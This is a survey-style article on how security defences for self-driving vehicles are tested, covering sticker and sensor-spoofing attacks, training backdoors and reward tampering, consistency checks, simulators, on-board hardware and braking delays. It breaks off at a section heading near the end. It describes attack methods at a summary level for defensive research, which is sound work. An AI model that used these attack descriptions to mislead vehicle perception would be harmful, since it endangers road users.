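# Testing security defences for self-driving vehicles: cost, simulators, on-board sensors and the full driving system

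## How a self-driving system works and how it is attacked and defended

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving vehicle for part or all of a trip. Cameras and other sensors measure the surroundings many times a second, and software called the driving stack turns those measurements into steering, throttle and braking. Much of the stack consists of machine-learning models, which can fail on inputs that an attacker has prepared, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it. Since 2017, researchers have steadily published such attacks, along with a smaller number of defences. A defence that works on test images may not work on a moving vehicle, and most of the difficulty lies in finding out whether it does.

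### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

As a car approaches a junction with a stop sign, its forward camera records a frame. In a modular system, which is a driving system made of separate parts, the frame goes first to perception, the part that finds objects and road layout in sensor data. There, an object detector, usually a neural network, marks and labels each region of the image that contains a vehicle, a pedestrian or a sign. A typical detector processes each frame independently of earlier ones.

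The tracker matches new detections with earlier ones and keeps a track for each object, which is an estimate of its position and motion. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position and corrects the prediction when a new measurement arrives. If the detector misses the sign in one frame, the tracker keeps the track going for a while using predictions alone.

Most robotaxis carry other sensors besides cameras. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of three-dimensional points. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed. Fusion merges these readings with the camera's, before or after tracking depending on the design. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, that a false reading from one sensor affects later stages of the system only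 if it dominates the merged result.

Meanwhile, localization works out the car's position, typically from satellite navigation and a detailed map. Prediction estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds, which is not necessary for a stop sign. Planning uses the objects, predictions, position and traffic rules to produce a trajectory, which here ends at the stop line. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. As the car slows on its way to the line, the sign appears slightly larger in the next frame.

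An end-to-end system replaces most of this chain with one learned model that maps sensor data to driving decisions or commands. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also titled *SoK*, wrote that industry used such designs only for demonstrations, because modular systems are easier to debug and to fit with fixed safety rules. That description is now out of date. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people use on ordinary roads, among the end-to-end designs. These designs are harder to defend because they lack the separate detector and tracker outputs that a defence can inspect in a modular system. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues note in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) that an error in an end-to-end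 system may enter at the sensor and appear only in the steering.

### Levels of automation and what the cars carry

SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale for how much of the driving the software does, from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. At Level 1 a feature handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, though at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person because it brings the vehicle to a safe state by itself if something fails, but it operates only within set limits of place, weather or speed. Level 5 has no such limits. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. NHTSA's *Levels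 of Automation*, a one-page summary from the US road-safety regulator, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

Level 2 cars and Level 4 robotaxis tend to carry different equipment, which affects the defences they can use. For its sixth-generation robotaxi system, Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of external microphones, with overlapping fields of view. According to Waymo (2026), lidar and radar provide redundancy when weather or dirt limits what a camera can detect. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, dropped ultrasonic sensors in 2022 and fits no lidar to its production cars, as DonanımHaber reported in *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*. Equipment does not strictly follow level, however, since Tesla's robotaxi service also relies on cameras alone, as Jacobs reported in *Tesla's robotaxi vision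 faces a reality check from Waymo's head start*. A defence that compares camera and lidar data could therefore run on the Waymo vehicle but not on Tesla's cars, which have no lidar.

### Kinds of attack

Opinion on how serious the threat is has already changed once. According to Shen and colleagues, a 2017 paper dismissed concerns about manipulated images in vehicle object detection, but two groups demonstrated working physical attacks on camera detectors the following year. Of the 54 attacks Shen and colleagues catalogue, 63% alter the physical surroundings, 28% target the sensors and 11% require access to the vehicle's software or its development.

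A physical-object attack changes the surface, shape or position of something on or near the road. The standard example is a stop sign with stickers on it, which a person can still read but the car's detector may miss. Other attacks have used patterns on road surfaces and oddly shaped obstacles. The attacker may want to cause a collision or a traffic violation, or only to strand the car, for instance by making it register an obstacle that blocks its lane.

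Sensor spoofing sends false signals to a sensor without changing anything on the road. Laser pulses can add points to a lidar's point cloud where there is no object, and fake satellite signals can shift the car's estimate of its position. Radar can also be spoofed. Cameras are vulnerable to bright light and to sound, which can disturb the motion sensors that stabilise the image.

In a compromised-software attack, the attacker is inside the system, either running a malicious program alongside the driving stack or sending false messages between its parts. This category also includes backdoors, where someone tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular image on a billboard.

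The remaining kind of attack aims at driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and reward. At each time step the software, called the agent, receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action, say braking or turning. It then receives a reward, a number that might be positive for progress towards the destination and negative for a collision. The policy is the rule that links observations to actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum

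R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An attacker can strike after training by altering the policy's inputs, either to lower its return or to bring the car to a place the attacker has chosen. An attacker can also strike during training. Demontis and colleagues give the example of tampered rewards that teach a car to keep left in a country that drives on the right. These attacks overlap with the other kinds, since "reinforcement learning" describes the target rather than the method of attack. Several of the published attacks on learned driving policies, for example, use patterns painted on the street.

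Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, a black-box attacker can only observe its inputs and outputs, and a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. Complete knowledge is unrealistic in practice, but assuming it lets testers measure the worst case. A defence also needs to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows the defence and tries to get round it.

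### Kinds of defence

A consistency check compares one source of information with another, or with physical rules, and flags disagreement. One published check compares the objects detected by lidar with those detected by a pair of cameras. Another looks for shadows in the lidar point cloud, because a solid object blocks the laser and no points should appear in the space behind it. A check can also work for a learned policy by predicting the next camera frame and comparing the action the policy would choose for that frame with the action it chooses for the real one.

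Robustness methods change the model. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks and retrain the model on them until it handles them correctly. This gives no formal guarantee, and an attack unlike those used in training may still succeed. Regularization penalizes the model during training when a small change in input causes a large change in output. Some versions provide a mathematical bound on the damage such a change can do. However, Shen and colleagues caution that these guarantees cover only small changes to the pixels of a digital image, and that extending them to stickers or spoofed signals remains an open problem. A third method, the ensemble, runs several models and combines their outputs.

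Input cleaning leaves the model alone and processes the sensor data on the way in, to remove whatever the attacker may have added.

A consistency check is a form of detection. It raises an alarm, and another part of the car must then decide whether to slow down, disregard a sensor or call the driver. Reacting to a false alarm may be dangerous. Adversarial training and input cleaning are forms of mitigation, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds but raises no alarm. Researchers also sort defences by when they act. Developers build a proactive defence, such as adversarial training, into the model before the car is driven. A reactive defence, such as a consistency check or input cleaning, runs and uses computing time while the car is moving.

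### Component-level tests, system-level tests and the closed loop

A component-level test examines one part of the driving stack alone. To test an object detector, for example, the tester feeds it images of an attacked sign and measures the attack success rate, which is the share of frames in which the detector misses the sign. A system-level test runs the whole driving stack and checks whether the vehicle crosses the stop line, leaves its lane or hits something. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure as behaviour that departs from the vehicle's functional or safety requirements, so a missed detection alone may not cause one.

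System-level tests run in a closed loop, meaning the car's actions change what its sensors receive next. If the car brakes, a sign ahead grows more slowly in the following frames, and the detector gets more chances to find it. Recorded video cannot reproduce this because the next frame is the same whether or not the car brakes.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, ran the same attacks through both kinds of test. They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them along the driving direction, from 45 metres away down to 4. For each stretch of road, they measured how often the detectors missed the sign. In a simulator, they then randomly deleted stop-sign detections at the miss rates measured outdoors. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, followed by a planner from Baidu's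 Apollo driving software and standard controllers for speed and steering.

The strongest attack succeeded in 71.2% of frames at component level, averaged over the distances, but every attack failed at system level. The simulated car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, because the tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

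The component score was also less impressive than it looks. Averaging Wang and colleagues' detection rates for the untouched sign in the same way gives a miss rate of about 66%. The detector, an older model called YOLO v2, found almost nothing beyond 20 metres, with or without stickers.

The attacks can still be harmful. When Wang and colleagues redesigned them to account for the whole vehicle, the rate of stop-line violations rose by around 70%. Their simulation may also have understated the attacks' effect, because its random deletions scatter the missed frames. A real detector may miss many frames in a row, which a tracker handles less well. Shen and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own simulation. Two of the three attacks they tried never caused a violation, but the third succeeded at 10 mph, because at that speed it hid the sign long enough for the tracker to drop it.

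Errors can grow or fade as they pass through the stack. Zhang and colleagues describe how tracking may turn an intermittent false object into a continuous one, and prediction may then extend its path into the car's path, so that the planner brakes hard for a vehicle that does not exist. A component-level score can therefore understate or overstate the effect of an attack or a defence.

### Four difficulties

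Demontis and colleagues surveyed the security of reinforcement learning and found very few defences that had been evaluated on a driving task, and none that had been tried on a real vehicle. They name four difficulties. Two of these, on-board hardware and whole-system evaluation, come from Shen and colleagues' survey of the driving stack in general, so the list applies well beyond reinforcement learning.

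They attribute the lack of vehicle tests to cost. They put the price of a suitable vehicle at over $20,000, more than most research laboratories can afford.

A simulator avoids that expense, but in their judgement it solves the problem only "to some degree". It can show whether a defence takes so much computing time that the car reacts too late. But its sensors are abstractions of real ones, its vehicle dynamics are simplified, and it models only part of the physical world. These gaps are serious when testing defences against physical attacks, such as putting ink on a sign or shining light into a lens.

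The defence should also need only hardware that vehicles usually already have. A manufacturer whose cars rely on cameras to drive is unlikely to add a lidar just for a security check, even if the check works well.

Finally, the evaluation has to test all the components together, because a defence may interact with other parts of the car. For example, an input-cleaning step that delivers each frame slightly late also delays the tracker and the brakes, and testing the detector alone would not reveal this delay.

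## How published defences have been tested

Few published defences have gone through a test of the whole system. The most detailed count comes from Shen and colleagues, who searched the leading security, computer-vision, machine-learning and robotics conferences from 2017 to 2021 and added a few well-known papers from elsewhere. They excluded papers that altered digital images without showing how an attacker could do the same to a vehicle, and papers about image classification in general. Of the remaining 53 papers, 48 presented new attacks and 8 presented defences, with three doing both.

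### What the defence papers tested

Shen and colleagues based their percentages on the entries in their tables, not on papers. A paper that attacks two parts of the driving stack, or proposes two defences, has two entries. Of the 63 entries (54 attacks and 9 defences), only 16 (25.4%) had a system-level test of any kind, in simulation or on a vehicle. For camera object detection, the most studied part of the stack, the share was 7.4%.

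All nine defences had component-level tests only, so none of the 16 was a defence. One paper, by Nassi and colleagues (2020) on false images that an attacker can show on a digital billboard, appears in both tables. The team tested the attack on a real vehicle in a closed loop, but tested the defence only as a component.

Component-level scores can be misleading about defences, just as they are about attacks. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on camera detection can reach a component-level success rate of 98% and still not affect the tracker. A defence that cut that rate to 60% would look impressive, but the car would have stopped at the sign even without it.

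Six of the nine defences are consistency checks, and the other three make the model more robust or clean its input. Nearly all of the nine protect camera or lidar perception. Neither lane detection nor perception that fuses several sensors had a defence, although researchers had published attacks on both.

Three of the eight defence papers included some form of adaptive attack, and the defence withstood it each time. Sun and colleagues designed attacks around their own defence's assumption about how solid objects block a lidar's laser. Liu and colleagues attacked the camera and the lidar at once, to test whether a check that compares the two would still detect the attack. Nassi and colleagues applied existing attack methods to their defence model, which is a weaker test because those methods were not designed for that defence.

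### Why attacks outnumber defences

Attacks make up 85.7% of the entries and defences 14.3%. In a 2021 survey of drone security, which Shen and colleagues use for comparison, 51% of the work was on attacks and 49% on defences, and every attack paper tested the whole drone. Among papers on attacks against speech recognition, 94% tested the whole system. Some of this gap probably has practical causes, since a small drone or a voice assistant is cheap and a failed experiment with one rarely endangers anybody.

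Shen and colleagues say defences are scarce partly because the field is young, and researchers have to discover attacks before they can defend against them. They also counted only defences designed for the attacks within their scope, which lowers the total. They left out general-purpose defences for machine-learning models because earlier studies had found them mostly ineffective against attacks on driving systems.

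Defence papers also have to show more than attack papers, which can succeed by showing one way in which one system fails. A defence paper has to show that the defence stops the attack, doesn't disrupt normal driving, and still works once the attacker knows about it. For defences that act while the car is moving, Demontis and colleagues also recommend measuring false alarms, delay, recovery after an attack and the effect on surrounding traffic. This is a lot more work, and much of it requires system-level tests that few groups have been able to run.

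### Missing code

Shen and colleagues also searched for the code behind each paper. Of the 34 papers from security conferences, 7 (20.6%) had released it, compared with more than 50% of papers from computer-vision and machine-learning conferences. The rate was lowest for attacks on sensors, where 1 paper in 12 had released its attack code. Three of the eight defence papers had released theirs.

According to Shen and colleagues, researchers probably release less code for attacks on self-driving vehicles because of the hardware involved. An attack on a lidar may depend on a laser, a custom circuit and careful alignment, which code alone will not reproduce, whereas an attack on speech recognition is a sound file that anyone can download and play. Secrecy seems a less likely explanation, since security researchers who work on speech recognition release code for about half of their security-conference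 papers.

If a defence's code is unavailable, researchers who want to compare it with another defence have to rebuild it from its description. If the rebuilt version performs badly, they cannot tell whether the defence is weak or their copy is faulty. Missing code also makes it harder to test the defence against adaptive attacks, because the tester needs to know exactly how the defence works.

Comparing defences requires common test scenarios as well as the defences' code, because system-level results depend heavily on the scenario. For example, a car needs far more room to brake on a highway than on a local road. In a stop-sign simulation by Shen and colleagues, the one attack that worked at 10 mph failed at every speed from 15 to 30 mph. Two teams testing the same defence at different speeds could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right. For this reason, Shen and colleagues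 proposed PASS, a shared test platform with common scenarios and measures.

Researchers can make hardware experiments reproducible. One team published the parts list, circuit details and procedure for its lidar-spoofing equipment, and other groups then built on that work. A cheaper option is to share a software model of what the attacker can do, such as how many false points a laser can add to a lidar scan. If someone has checked the model against real equipment, other researchers can use it to test a defence without owning the laser.

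### Two defences for learned driving policies

For reinforcement learning, which is used to train some driving policies, a survey by Demontis and colleagues covers 86 studies, and its current version includes papers from 2025. It lists about 35 papers on defences overall, but for driving and traffic control it lists 13 attack papers and names only two defences. One was tested on a straight road and the other at an intersection with several cars.

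Demontis and colleagues found that nobody had tested a defence on a real vehicle, but the defences they surveyed were all for reinforcement learning, not for object detectors, lidar or satellite navigation. Their count of two driving defences is probably too low, because their own table includes two further papers from 2024 with autonomous driving in the title, one by He and colleagues and one by Wang and Aouf. Another passage in the survey gives the number as one.

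The straight-road study, *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), is mainly a way of measuring existing defences. It took nine published training methods and calculated how much tampering the resulting policies could withstand in four simulated environments: the Atari games Pong and Freeway, a pole-balancing task, and a driving environment called Highway.

The policies they studied give each available action a score, which estimates the return that would follow, and then take the action with the highest score. Wu and colleagues add random noise to the observation many times over, average the scores and use the averages to choose. Let q₁ and q₂ be the average scores of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The certified radius is then

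r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If an attacker's change to the observation is smaller than r, the chosen action stays the same, whatever the change looks like. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, for instance, r is about 0.03. Adding more noise increases σ, but it also tends to bring the two scores closer together, so the radius does not simply grow.

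Wu and colleagues also calculated a minimum return for a whole run. One of their methods follows every sequence of actions that an attack of a given size could cause and takes the worst outcome. They then attacked the policies to check their results, and the return never fell below the calculated minimum.

It is hard to say what this guarantee means for a car on a road. Like the guarantees that regularization can give, it covers small digital changes, not stickers or spoofed signals. The search for the worst outcome assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is not true of traffic. The tests measured radii and returns, not collisions. The ranking of the training methods also changed between the two Atari games, with RadialRL best on Freeway and SA-MDP best on Pong. Results that do not carry over from one simple game to another are weak evidence about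 driving.

The intersection study, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025), is closer to real driving. It used CARLA, a driving simulator that generates camera images. Several cars approach an intersection, share what their cameras observe, and all run the same learned policy. The attacker slightly alters the images in ways calculated to maximise the risk of a collision. Because the cars share observations, one altered image can mislead several of them.

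The defence adds a second network that estimates the future risk to each car and to the group. Training then looks for a policy that earns the highest return under the worst such attack while keeping the risk within a limit. Wang, Wang and Aouf report that the policy performed well with and without attacks.

Both studies tested their defences in a closed loop, whereas none of the nine defences in the 2022 survey was tested that way. Both are weak on realism, because the attacker edits the policy's input directly rather than altering it through a printed pattern, a lens or a change of light. The intersection defence also assumes that cars exchange data with one another. Both studies would probably have been left out under Shen and colleagues' inclusion rule, so the counts in the two surveys cannot be added together.

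### What has changed since 2022

The figures from Shen and colleagues cover research up to 2021, and the field has grown a good deal since. The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues covers 121 papers published between 2015 and 2025, and its table of defences cites more than 50 works. That count is not directly comparable with the earlier eight, because it includes work on drones and ground robots as well as cars. It also includes ordinary sensor-fusion methods that make attacks harder, though their designers may have aimed only for accuracy.

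The table also groups defences by type and does not record whether each was tested at component or system level, so it cannot be used to update the 25.4% figure. The intersection study shows that some defences are now tested in closed loop.

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that existing robust driving policies are trained against short-sighted attacks, which aim at immediate damage, and that this limits how well they cope with an attacker who plans ahead. A good score against the kind of attack used in training may therefore overstate how secure a policy is.

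In a newer count, Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization had been tried on a system that fuses several sensors. Many of the other 55 might fail on a car with both cameras and lidar, because an object that disappears from one sensor's data may still show up in the other's. A defence that stops such an attack in a camera-only test may therefore add little protection to that car, but much more to one that relies on cameras alone.

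## Fitting the defence to the sensors and computer already on the vehicle

A defence has to work with the sensors a car already has for driving and share the car's computer with the rest of the driving software. As Demontis and colleagues argue, a camera-only car is unlikely to get a lidar just for security.

The reasons are mostly commercial. Mass-market lidars now cost about $200 each, so a company that builds a million cars a year would spend about $200 million a year on the sensors alone. It would also have to find room for each one on the bodywork, align it with the cameras, keep it clean and process its data. The benefit is uncertain. According to *WARNING*, a Duke University article about his group's work, lidar-spoofing researcher Miroslav Pajic sees little risk of anyone setting up lasers to trick individual cars on a highway, though he thinks the risk is much greater for military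 vehicles. Adding a lidar also gives attackers another sensor to spoof.

### Five conditions for practical use

Shen and colleagues list five properties that make a defence easier to deploy. It should add almost no delay, because the driving stack works in real time. It should need little extra computing power, because the stack may already use all of the on-board computer's capacity. Developers should not have to train a new model or gather a new training dataset for it. It should also need no change to the vehicle's hardware.

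The table applies these conditions to the nine defences in the survey, and to the one that did worst, a check that uses stereo cameras.

| Property | Defences that have it, out of nine | Stereo-camera check |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible delay | 4 (unknown for another 4) | No |
| Negligible extra computing | 2 | No |
| No model training | 2 | No |
| No additional dataset | 4 | No |
| No hardware change | 8 | No |

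Sun and colleagues' check on lidar shadows is the only defence with all five. It uses data the lidar already produces and needs no additional model.

The stereo-camera check, which compares lidar detections with those from a pair of cameras, comes from Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*. The two cameras sit a known distance apart, so an object appears at slightly different positions in their images, and the size of the shift gives its distance:

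Z = f × b / d

Here Z is the distance to the object, f the focal length in pixels, b the spacing between the cameras and d the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, an object 50 metres away shifts by 6 pixels. If the software measures 5 pixels, it places the object at 60 metres. A check using these cameras would have to tolerate differences of about 10 metres at that range to avoid false alarms from ordinary measurement errors.

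Many cars have several cameras but no stereo pair, which is two cameras a known distance apart that view the same scene. Shen and colleagues also report that the check could not keep up with the frame rates of the camera and the lidar. A check that takes three frame intervals per comparison has to skip two of every three frames or fall further behind. Yet this is one of the few defences that its designers tested against an attacker who knew about it, and it still detected attacks on both sensors at once, so good detection results don't show whether a defence will fit on a car.

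The five conditions are not equally important, so a score out of five would be misleading. A developer can train a model once and copy it to every car, but a second camera adds to the cost of every car. Excessive delay may rule a defence out altogether. For the four defences with unknown timing, the papers don't give enough information to judge whether the delay is acceptable.

### Which sensors are on board

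Whether a defence needs new hardware depends on the car. On Tesla's camera-only cars, a defence has to compare camera frames with one another, with physical rules or with other information the car already has. It might check the satellite position against the lane markings in the image. Waymo positions its robotaxi's short-range lidars to cover the same areas as the cameras, so the software can attach accurate distances to what the images show. A camera-lidar check on the robotaxi could reuse a comparison the car already makes for driving.

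Equipment also changes between generations. Electrek reports that Waymo's previous system had 29 cameras and five lidars, and that the cost target for the new hardware is under $20,000 per unit. A defence that relied on overlapping views from the 29 cameras might not work with the current 13.

The camera-only example now describes fewer cars because lidar prices have fallen sharply. Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, sells its mass-market lidar for $200, while lidar products on sale around 2017 cost about $30,000, as 中尾 reported in *ロボタクシー市場シェアトップだから語れるLiDAR最新動向* (2026). That price is consistent with the company's accounts. Hesai (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $126.9 million on shipments of 628,275 lidars, which is at most about $202 per lidar because the revenue includes other products. American-made units still cost $1,000 or more, according to ITC.ua's *Вже не преміум-фіча*.

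Carmakers in China installed 3.21 million lidars in passenger cars in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and the installation rate reached 18.5% in December, according to *China and Global LiDAR Application Research Report 2025-2026* (2026). Bohao's supplier figures in *Rankings of ADAS component suppliers in China* (2026) add up to about 3.8 million for the first nine months of 2026. ITC.ua reports that lidar may reach cars priced from 60,000 yuan (roughly $9,000) this year. It also quotes a vice-president of the American carmaker Rivian calling the company's decision to add lidar obvious.

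These companies are buying lidar to improve driving, and a security check can use it at no extra hardware cost. How much of the surroundings the check can cover depends on how many lidars the car has, and a single roof-mounted unit may cover only part. Hesai (2025) expects Level 3 cars to carry three to six, worth roughly $500 to $1,000 per car. A defence tested with lidar coverage all round the car may therefore suit a robotaxi or a Level 3 car but not a cheap car with one lidar, so a paper should state which kind of vehicle the defence is meant for.

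### When one attack misleads two sensors

A second sensor helps a consistency check only if the attack does not mislead both. Suppose an attack misleads the camera and the lidar in 20% of frames each. If the errors are independent, both sensors are wrong together in 4% of frames (0.2 × 0.2). If the same object causes both errors in the same frames, the figure is 20%, and the second sensor does not help the check.

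Many attacks affect only one sensor. A sticker changes the colour of a sign but hardly changes its shape, so the lidar points stay much the same. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier lidar-spoofing attacks, which had worked against lidar-only perception, could not disrupt a system that fused lidar with a camera.

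That result does not hold for every spoofed signal. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so it may not expose a false lidar reading in the same direction as a real car but at the wrong distance. Pajic, who also worked on the fusion study, recommends stereo cameras for this reason. According to the Duke article, however, nobody has sufficiently validated software for deciding whether lidar and stereo data agree, or what the car should do if they don't.

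Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tried to mislead both sensors at once by altering the shape of a solid object, such as a traffic cone made to look slightly worn or broken. Shape affects both the camera's pixels and the lidar's points. They targeted the fusion algorithms in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving stacks. They tested three types of object, each placed in 100 recorded driving scenes, and the fused system failed to detect the object in more than 91% of trials. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs but never crashed with a normal cone.

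The physical evidence is less complete. A lidar on a real vehicle missed the 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but Cao and colleagues tested the camera and lidar together only in a miniature set-up. There, both failed to detect the object at 85–90% of 20 randomly chosen positions. They also assumed that the attacker fully knew the fusion algorithm. The attack succeeded about 75% of the time on average against algorithms it was not designed for.

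A consistency check would probably miss this attack, since the camera and lidar data both show an empty road. Radar might still detect the object, but Cao and colleagues attacked only camera and lidar, and changing an object's shape can also change its radar reflections. Sensors can also fail together for simpler reasons, such as dirt or glare on a windscreen that affects both cameras behind it. A malicious program on the car's computer could also alter the data from every sensor. A test of a cross-check should therefore include at least one attack on both of the sources it compares, as Liu and Park's did.

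### Help from outside the vehicle

Sensors on other cars or at the roadside can supply more independent data. A roadside camera records a stop sign from a different angle, and a laser aimed at one car's lidar is unlikely to affect the car in front. A camera-only car could check its detections against this data without carrying a second type of sensor.

But somebody has to install and maintain roadside units, and a car gets no help where there are none. The car also needs a radio link, and it has to work out where the other sensor was and when it took its measurement. Shen and colleagues note that driving stacks mostly aim to use on-board sensors alone. A defence that depends on outside messages would need a fallback for when those messages stop, and a test should cover this.

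The messages may also be false. Demontis and colleagues warn that attackers can tamper with data on the network, take over some of the vehicles or coordinate several malicious vehicles. In one attack they describe, colluding vehicles tried to shorten their journeys by duplicating their presence in the data sent to a traffic-control system. An attacker might need only access to the network instead of a laser at the roadside.

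Level 4 vehicles already depend on one outside source of information, a detailed map that includes road layout and signs. If the map shows a stop sign that the camera has missed, the car has good reason to slow down. The map has to stay current, and Shen and colleagues say that a Waymo vehicle that finds roadworks shares the change with the rest of the fleet in real time. They name this update channel as a possible target for attack.

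### What a delay costs on the road

If a defence delays braking by a time t, the car travels an extra distance

s = v × t

before it starts to slow down, where v is its speed. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, 100 milliseconds (ms) of added processing costs 1.3 metres and 300 ms costs 4.0 metres. At 60 mph the distances double.

Starting to brake a few metres late can make a big difference. Suppose a car braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, would stop just short of an obstacle. If it starts braking 1.3 metres late, it hits the obstacle at almost 10 mph, and if it starts 4.0 metres late, at about 17 mph.

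Driving stacks are already slow enough for such delays to matter. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured how long obstacle detection takes in Apollo and Autoware. In Apollo, detection in camera images took 8 ms on average and fusion took 4 ms, but detection in lidar data took 116 ms. Autoware's lidar detection took 128.1 ms. A defence that delayed lidar data by 100 ms would nearly double Apollo's lidar detection time, and a 300 ms delay would more than triple it.

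Delay also reduces the number of frames the stack can process. A lidar that scans ten times a second delivers a frame every 100 ms, and if the software needs longer than that, it has to drop frames. Apollo dropped 52.7% of lidar frames when Pham and colleagues fed it a recording with 20 scans a second, twice its default rate. Autoware dropped 6.8% with simulated traffic. Apollo's fusion step waits for the lidar, so a dropped lidar frame also wastes the work already done on the matching camera images.

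Even a small delay can therefore cause problems. Pham and colleagues altered lidar data so that the detector found more objects, which raised its average processing time by up to 11.5 ms. At 30 mph the car covers only 15 cm in that time, but they estimated that the share of dropped frames rose by 9%, and the predicted paths of other road users changed significantly. A defence that adds 11.5 ms to the same step could have a similar effect.

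An input-cleaning step delays the whole stack, whereas a consistency check can run alongside the detector, so a slow check delays only the alarm. If the check and the detector share a processor, however, they may slow each other down.

Pham and colleagues ran their tests on a workstation with a 16-core processor and a desktop graphics card. Times on a vehicle's computer could be quite different, so a paper that describes a defence as fast should report which computer was used and what else was running on it. Average times are not enough, because lidar detection takes longer when more objects are in view, and a late reaction is most likely to hurt someone at a crowded junction.

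### Do proactive defences avoid the problem?

Demontis and colleagues consider many proactive defences more practical than reactive ones because they add no computation while the car is driving. Adversarial training, for example, takes extra time during development, but the finished model runs as fast as one trained without it.

This is true of adversarial training, but not of the two groups as a whole. Three of the four defences with negligible delay in Shen and colleagues' survey are consistency checks, which are reactive. Some proactive defences also add computation while the car is driving. An ensemble runs several models for each decision. The certified policies that Wu and colleagues studied, which Demontis and colleagues class as proactive, score many noisy copies of each observation before choosing an action. Shen and colleagues also warn that methods with mathematical guarantees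 generally have high overhead and might not meet a car's real-time limits.

Proactive defences may have another cost, which a stopwatch does not measure. A model that has learned to resist attacks may perform slightly worse on ordinary roads, and Demontis and colleagues recommend measuring this trade-off. The car pays for the lost performance on every trip, but benefits from the defence only when someone attacks it. In terms of failures alone, the defence is worthwhile if

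a × B > (1 − a) × C

where a is the share of situations in which there is an attack, B is the fall in the failure rate under attack, and C is the rise in the failure rate without one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has altered one stop sign in 100,000, and that the defence reduces failures at those signs from 50% to 10%. The defence then prevents about four failures per million signs. If it causes more than four extra failures per million ordinary signs, it does more harm than good.

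A test on a few thousand ordinary images could not detect such a small rise. The calculation is crude, since an attacker may choose the most dangerous junction and a missed frame does not always lead to a missed stop. But it shows that reporting a small loss of accuracy on normal images is not enough to justify a defence. A reactive check that only raises alarms leaves the model's normal performance unchanged, but false alarms and the car's reactions to them can still disrupt ordinary driving.

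Retraining also has to fit into the development schedule. Each time the manufacturer replaces the model, it has to repeat the adversarial training and the tests that follow. A check that compares the model's outputs with physical rules may need only new thresholds.

### Data that only a simulator can supply

A simulator records the exact position, speed and type of every object it creates. Researchers need this information to score a test, for example to establish whether the car stopped before the line, but the test becomes unrealistic if the defence uses it too. A check that compares the camera's detections with the simulator's list of objects will catch nearly every sign the camera misses, but no real car has such a list.

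The less obvious cases involve data that resembles a sensor reading. The CARLA simulator offers a depth channel, an image that gives the distance to the surface at each pixel. In *Talk Proposal*, Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) showed that an ordinary object detector could find a stop sign using this channel alone. They suggested depth as a possible defence, since an attacker would then have to change the sign's shape as well as its colours.

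The idea is reasonable, and Cornelius and colleagues said only that depth "might provide some defensive capability" for objects with a distinct shape. But a real car has to estimate depth from stereo images, whose errors grow with distance, or from a lidar, which may place only a few points on a distant sign. The detector may not recognise an octagon in such data. Depth would also help little with a speed-limit sign, whose meaning depends on its number rather than its shape.

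A reader can spot this problem by listing each of the defence's inputs and checking which part of a real car would supply it. Inputs described as "ground truth", "semantic segmentation camera" or "vehicle state from the simulator" need a closer look. A semantic segmentation camera, which labels every pixel with the correct type of object, exists only in simulation. On the road, a neural network has to produce those labels, and an attack may mislead that network too.

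Simulated inputs are acceptable in an early experiment if the researchers disclose them and then degrade them in realistic ways. They can add noise to the positions, remove some detections, delay the data, or replace the perfect labels with the output of a real detector. If the defence still works, the result is much more convincing. A check that never raises a false alarm in hundreds of simulated trips may be very good, or it may be comparing the car's sensors with the simulator's perfect data.

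## What a test vehicle costs and what can replace it

Demontis and colleagues price a test vehicle at more than $20,000, and Shen and colleagues price it at $250,000. Both cite the same news article, so different cars or years cannot explain the gap.

### Two prices from one article

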